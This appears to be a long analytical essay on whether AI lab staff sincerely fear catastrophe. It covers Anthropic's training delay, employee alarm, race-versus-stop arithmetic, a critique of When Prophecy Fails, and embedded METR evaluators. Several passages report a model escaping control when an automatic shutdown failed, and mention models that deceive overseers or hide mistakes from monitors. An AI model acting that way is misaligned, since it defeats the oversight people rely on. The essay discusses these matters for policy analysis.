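The timing doesn't support the idea that Anthropic delayed training to lift its share price. A spokesperson had already mentioned the delay to Axios for a story published on November 24, and the run was due to start that month. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the essay, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. The dip might have affected when Amodei chose to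 publicize the delay, or how much he emphasized it.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post had other suspicions. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end around the time a new Congress took office. A third thought Anthropic could wait without losing ground because OpenAI had lost about as much time in the autumn and the Chinese labs were falling behind. Even if the third commenter was right, the concern could be sincere, since people who want to slow down will do it when it sets them back least.

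Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic uses its computers and researchers on other work in the meantime, it loses much less than six weeks of progress. One of the same commenters points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may set it back more.

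The evidence suggests that the delay was real and the motives were mixed. The head of a listed company would take a large legal risk by inventing a delay, and many employees would know. It is harder to tell how much the company changed its plans. Internal schedules from October would show whether it had intended to start in November, and the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be able to find out.

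### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The number is small mainly because research continues during the delay. By January, the staff will have several more weeks of improvements to put into the new model, so it should be better than the one they would have started in November.

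Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland modeled both waits, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
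|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
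| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again to every new model, but researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. For the waiting periods, Lifland also assumes that the rule stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

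The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day promise almost too inadequate for words. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the critical level. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days if research stopped during each wait.

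Three days is short by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But his stated aim for the six weeks was to improve one model's alignment and security. If the staff find a serious flaw in that time, the delay could be worthwhile even if superintelligence arrives no later. The estimates are a stronger objection to the claim that the delay meaningfully slows the race.

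### Staff who doubt the models can be released

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make those models safe enough to release. They also said that recent advances had shocked even the companies' researchers.

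Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies and never offering them to the public.

Keeping a model inside the lab protects against some dangers better than others. It removes most of the risk that a terrorist will use the model to build a weapon. It does less about the risk that the model will escape human control, because the model is already in the lab, perhaps helping to design its successor. An employee who mainly fears terrorism could therefore support internal use as a safe compromise, while one who fears losing control of the model might think internal use keeps most of the danger and reduces public scrutiny.

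Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputed that employees have these doubts.

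Less than a week later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause is close to part of what the worried employees wanted. But the filters are meant to stop customers from misusing the models, and Anthropic can keep using the models internally, so the pause does little to address the fear that the models themselves are dangerous.

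Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Samuel Marks's remark in September that people at Anthropic were more worried the more senior they were. He may have meant senior researchers, or Mills's sources may have been thinking mostly of other executives. Executives may also be just as worried as their staff but willing to take a larger risk.

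Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, so Mills probably didn't mistake one resentful team's view for a widespread one. But we can't tell from them what share of either company agrees, because some may not work there and alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter. The report is most useful as evidence of which options employees are seriously discussing. In 2023 Kevin Roose found Anthropic's staff worrying about what might happen if powerful systems arrived too soon, and three years later some of them were arguing about whether to train another one.

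### How employees' fears reach a decision, or don't

Employees have influence partly because they are hard to replace. That is why Freedman could argue that OpenAI needed to pause to keep its researchers, and why Amodei asks recruits to tell other companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Mowshowitz objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so its competitors may get a false idea of what researchers care about. A lab can also ignore pressure from worried researchers if it can hire enough people who aren't worried or replace the worried ones with AI.

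Test results give worried staff an argument that a commercial manager can't easily dismiss. OpenAI slowed Astra because of only preliminary test evidence about the model's hacking ability. Alignment is much harder to test. An evaluator can watch a model break into a computer, but no single result shows that it will stay obedient once it is more powerful. Freedman told Axios that the length and rigor of the companies' safety efforts would depend partly on how difficult alignment is to verify. Tests for loss of control are therefore less likely than tests for hacking to produce a clear result that would trigger a rule.

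Written rules can also leave too much open. A week after the September escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational", so it could fall short without breaking a commitment. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argues that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. That is sensible, but for now the company usually decides what is reasonable.

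Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research. A cap doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous, so it leaves less room for wishful thinking. But it would also slow harmless research, which gives labs a reason to resist it.

Even a clear rule works only if someone can enforce it in time. In August, OpenAI's new procedure was to alert its safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. In the September escape, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop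 a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Even when there is a way to stop a computer, somebody has to give the order. An engineer can halt one run for an afternoon without threatening the company. Executives and directors decide whether to hold back a finished product for a year, which could cost billions of dollars. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, which would take the final decision away from people who own shares in the company.

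### When the same fear is a reason to hurry

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, offers a calculation that may explain why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but won't stop alone. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic keeps racing and has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

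0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

If a lab stops and nobody else does, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 60%. Someone who accepts these numbers should keep racing, even with a 30% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that stopping might persuade the others to slow down too, and that a slower, joint effort would go well 90% of the time. If *q* is the chance that the others follow, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

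90% × *q* + 60% × (1 − *q*) = 60% + 30% × *q*

This is more than 70% when *q* is above one third. Two employees who agree completely about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic should stop. One who thinks there is an even chance that competitors would follow should want it to stop, and one who puts the chance at one in ten should want it to continue.

A lab's confidence in itself also affects the decision. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk of doom below 1% if Anthropic gets there first under his leadership. If the chance of success in that case is 99% and the other numbers stay the same, racing gives a 79.5% chance of success overall, and stopping makes sense only if *q* is above 65%. The case for racing is stronger because Anthropic trusts itself more, even though its fear of what a competitor would build hasn't changed.

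Nobody knows what *q* is. In September, the labs' leaders agreed with Amodei within a day, and employees of several labs had asked in "Pacing the Frontier" for the tools to slow down together. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had opposed slowing down two days before the essay. Axios reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a joint slowdown would have many powerful opponents. It might also be illegal, and TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's proposal has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

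## What each kind of source can and cannot establish

Nobody can directly check what people at AI labs believe. Outsiders can only observe what those people do because of their beliefs, such as answering a survey, confiding in a colleague, posting a warning or delaying a release. Sources differ in which of these actions they record and in how easily someone can distort the evidence.

| Source | Who controls access | Who is missing | What the speaker may gain | Can others check it? | Which sense of belief it reaches |
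|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded reporting | The lab | Staff the reporter never meets, and labs that invite nobody | A better image for the employer | Partly, if speakers are named | Talk among colleagues, with a guest present |
| Anonymous sources | The source and the reporter | People with no reason to call | Influence or revenge, at little risk | Rarely | Secondhand talk among colleagues |
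| Fieldwork | The group under study | People who left or never joined | A sympathetic hearing | Rarely, since field notes are private | Talk and everyday conduct |
| Leaks and court records | Leakers, litigants and judges | Anything nobody wrote down | An advantage in a dispute | Yes, for the wording | Private talk and decisions |
| Surveys | The researcher | People who don't answer | Almost nothing | Yes, if the data are public | Survey answers |
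| Public statements | The speaker | People who keep quiet | Reputation, money or policy | Yes for the wording, no for the motive | Public statements, and conduct if speaking is costly |

### Reporters inside the labs

A reporter who visits a lab can show that a belief exists there, but can't easily show how common it is. Suppose 5% of the staff expect AI to kill everyone, and a reporter interviews 15 employees chosen at random. The chance of interviewing at least one believer is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, and readers may well remember that interview most. Failing to find a belief can be more informative, because if 20% of the staff held it, the chance of missing all of them in 15 interviews would be only about 3.5%.

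No lab lets reporters choose interviewees at random. Press officers accompanied Gideon Lewis-Kraus around Anthropic, and Kevin Roose was there at the company's invitation. Karen Hao partly avoided this problem at OpenAI by also interviewing former employees and other outsiders, though people who have left a company are not a representative sample either.

### Anonymous sources

Anonymity lets people say things they could be fired for, but it also lets them exaggerate without embarrassment. The early reports on Sam Altman's firing relied on anonymous sources, and later sworn testimony pointed to a different cause.

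A large number of anonymous sources is more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether they learned the same thing separately. Suppose each source multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5, because people are one and a half times as likely to say it if it is true as if it is false. With 25 independent sources, the odds are multiplied by:

1.5²⁵ ≈ 25,000

A reader who started out thinking the odds were 100 to 1 against the claim should now think they are about 250 to 1 in favor. But suppose the 25 people belong to three circles of friends, and everyone in a circle repeats what one member said. There are then only three independent sources, and the factor is:

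1.5³ ≈ 3.4

The same reader should still think the claim is false, at odds of about 30 to 1.

Sources who are friends hear some things from each other and see other things for themselves. Axios's story about staff who doubt that their strongest models can be released safely drew on more than two dozen people "familiar with" the debates. That phrase could describe someone who argued in the meetings or someone who heard about them from a friend. Readers could judge the story better if reporters said how many of their sources had witnessed what they described.

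The figure of 1.5 may also be too high. At a company with 4,000 employees, 200 are worried if the share of worried employees is 5%, and 2,000 if it is 50%. A reporter who looks for 25 worried people can find them in either case, so finding them is only weak evidence of how common worry is. If each source multiplies the odds by only 1.05, even 25 fully independent sources multiply them by about 3.4, the same as the three circles.

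### Fieldwork and "When Prophecy Fails"

Fieldworkers stay longer than reporters and can see whether people's actions match their words. But a long stay also gives them more chances to change the group, and readers usually have to trust notes they can't see. Both problems affected *When Prophecy Fails*, the most famous study of a group that expected the end of the world.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is about the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking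 converts, which they had hardly done before. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with each other or with the facts, and sometimes respond by defending a belief harder.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025), which draws on Festinger's unsealed papers, found that the researchers' own notes contradict much of this. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's follower Charles Laughead wrote the first letter announcing the prophecy, and a magazine printed it in September 1954, although *When Prophecy Fails* says nobody published it. Before the predicted date of the flood, Festinger and Schachter watched members work on five visiting teenagers and described a "vigorous attempt to sell those kids" on being saved.

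The book also interprets similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a man who came to sell cemetery lots spent over an hour hearing about the prophecy, and the book treats this as part of a period of little recruiting. On December 18, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of how the group tried to win converts.

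After the flood failed to arrive, the group soon fell apart. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers, but Kelly examined 24 volumes of her teachings from after the failure and found no defense of the prophecy.

Riecken had meanwhile become a spiritual authority in the group he was studying. Members called him Brother Henry, and Martin told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God." On the night the saucers didn't come, he mocked her first attempt to explain their absence and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead gave a speech that included the line "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as support for Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and began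 writing a new message, which said the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Her followers' eagerness to publicize that message became the book's main evidence that the failed prophecy had strengthened them.

Other observers also influenced the group. One, Liz Williams, got in by inventing a dream about a luminous man who saved her from a flood. According to the notes, Martin accepted her arrival, and that of another observer, as "independent confirmation of the whole business," when both had come to study the group. The researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

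The original has some defenders, including the historian Aaron Gulyas, who told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, and that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly argues that belief in UFOs was common in their circles and that only belief in the specific prophecy should count. That is a fair reading of what the book claimed. But Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds a lot like reinterpreting a failed prophecy to save it.

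The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a coauthor defend the theory more than the book. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), they write that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory. They also write that Festinger and his colleagues set out five conditions for belief to intensify and never said it always would. If they are right, cognitive dissonance may be real even though Martin's group is a poor example of it.

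Kelly has his own theory that failed prophecies usually destroy the movements that make them. Melton defends the opposite view in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, and Kelly disputes it partly by arguing that two of the five groups Melton cites as survivors disintegrated immediately. So Kelly also found what he expected. But he has put copies of the archival documents online, where anyone who doubts him can read them, while readers of the original had to wait almost seventy years to see them.

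Nobody has accused a reporter or academic at an AI lab of anything like Riecken's conduct, but they could have a milder influence of the same kind. Employees might tell a visitor that they are afraid, and new recruits might then read the visitor's article as an outsider's confirmation that there is something to fear. An observer looking for apocalyptic belief may also leave out people who never think about the subject, because they have little to say about it.

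Kelly thinks we would understand such groups better if more researchers joined them. An ethnographer at a lab could guard against Riecken's mistakes by writing down predictions before the fieldwork starts, recording when their own question or remark prompted what someone said, and letting other scholars see the notes, with names removed. *When Prophecy Fails* gives no good reason to think that employees who expect disaster before 2030 would become more fervent if 2030 came without one.

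### Documents, surveys and public statements

The notes that discredited the book show why private documents are valuable. The researchers wrote them for each other and recorded awkward facts that the published account left out. The emails among OpenAI's founders are useful for the same reason. But a lawsuit only brings out what is relevant to the dispute. Elon Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so nobody had to search the files for employees' views on extinction. The next batch of documents may also be less revealing, because executives who have seen their colleagues' messages read out in court have good reason to discuss sensitive matters in person.

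Surveys have nearly the opposite strengths. Other researchers can repeat them a year later to see what has changed. Even allowing for people who don't respond, surveys are the only source in the table that could show how common a belief is. They are poor at showing how much the belief matters to respondents, because ticking "10%" takes a few seconds and commits them to nothing.

A public statement has a known author, date and exact wording, so a reader can compare what Altman told Congress in 2023 with what he told it in 2025. Silence is much harder to interpret, particularly where non-disparagement agreements have discouraged people from speaking. Statements are most informative when they could hurt the speaker. An employee who criticizes the company just before a share sale takes a risk that one who praises its caution does not.

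### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has also had outsiders who are neither journalists nor academics. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

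Few outsiders have had as much access to an AI lab as the METR team at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving the team "employee-like access." Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that its six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Lewis-Kraus, by comparison, couldn't enter the floors where people had their desks.

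Under the terms Сизов describes, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was removed. METR had less freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

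The first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much evidence such terms can still keep from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the October terms, perhaps because the work began in August. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

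A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, December 4, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). A confidential copy would let a few legislators check METR's reasoning, but everyone else would still have to take their word for it.

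Whether METR is independent enough is also in dispute. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and the two organizations' staff are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. These ties don't make its findings wrong, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. But if its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers have spent years discussing AI risk with the same people, their agreement on a matter of judgment should count as less than two independent opinions.

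METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what its staff believe. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used the staff interviews as evidence on that question, much as METR (2025) had used interviews with key employees in an earlier review of a risk report. The interviews don't establish how many people at Anthropic fear extinction.

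Even so, this kind of access can provide evidence about belief that a press visit can't, because evaluators can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

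In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference is small, but it affected how safe the company appeared. Evaluators could also compare Anthropic's internal and public documents on loss of control. If the internal documents put the danger much higher or much lower, that would be better evidence of what the company believes than anything in its prospectus.

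OpenAI has a similar arrangement with more organizations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organization to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if a report on a model's dangers came out after the model did. The assessors again study the technology and how the company manages it. According to OpenAI, outside testing of an earlier model, GPT-5, covered topics including scheming, deception and hacking, all of which concern what a model does.

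Embedded evaluators would be well placed to run the survey of employees' beliefs that nobody has published, since they could use the company's own staff list and keep individual answers from the employer. They could also compare safety staff with capabilities staff, and new hires with long-serving employees. The lab would have to let them publish the results before it sees them, because readers would distrust any results it released if it could suppress embarrassing ones.

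### Sincerity, expertise and truth

Even if such a survey found that most lab employees sincerely expect a catastrophe, they could still be wrong. Charles Laughead, a physician, lost his job for trying to spread Martin's prophecy of a flood and said he had "cut every bridge." His sacrifices are strong evidence that he believed the prophecy, but they have no bearing on whether a flood was coming. They may even have made the belief harder to give up, since he said he couldn't afford to doubt.

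A warning can be true even if the person giving it has bad motives. A locksmith who exaggerates the number of burglaries to sell locks is still right that burglaries happen. Even if every statement Anthropic has made about extinction were marketing, the danger could be just as great.

Laughead had no special knowledge of floods, but AI researchers can say how current models behave, how quickly they are improving and how often safety methods fail. The probability of extinction also depends on how governments react, whether rival companies cooperate and what a superintelligence could do. Nobody is an expert on superintelligence, because nobody has observed one. Geoffrey Hinton takes the danger of extinction seriously, and Yann LeCun has dismissed it. Both are among the most accomplished researchers in the field, so we can't choose between their views by deferring to experts.

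These forecasters also learn very little from experience. A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can see whether it rains on about a tenth of such days. Suppose one AI researcher puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an outsider finds them equally credible. The outsider can compare the forecasts afterward only if humanity survives, an outcome the first researcher gave a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Survival should lower the outsider's probability that the first researcher's estimate is the better one from 50% to 47%.

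Insiders' testimony is most useful on smaller questions that tests can answer, such as whether a model hides its mistakes from the people checking its work, or whether a new monitor catches it doing so. An Anthropic researcher who says that the latest model deceived its overseers is reporting an observation that METR might be able to confirm. The same researcher's 10% estimate draws on such observations, but also on guesses about machines that don't exist yet.
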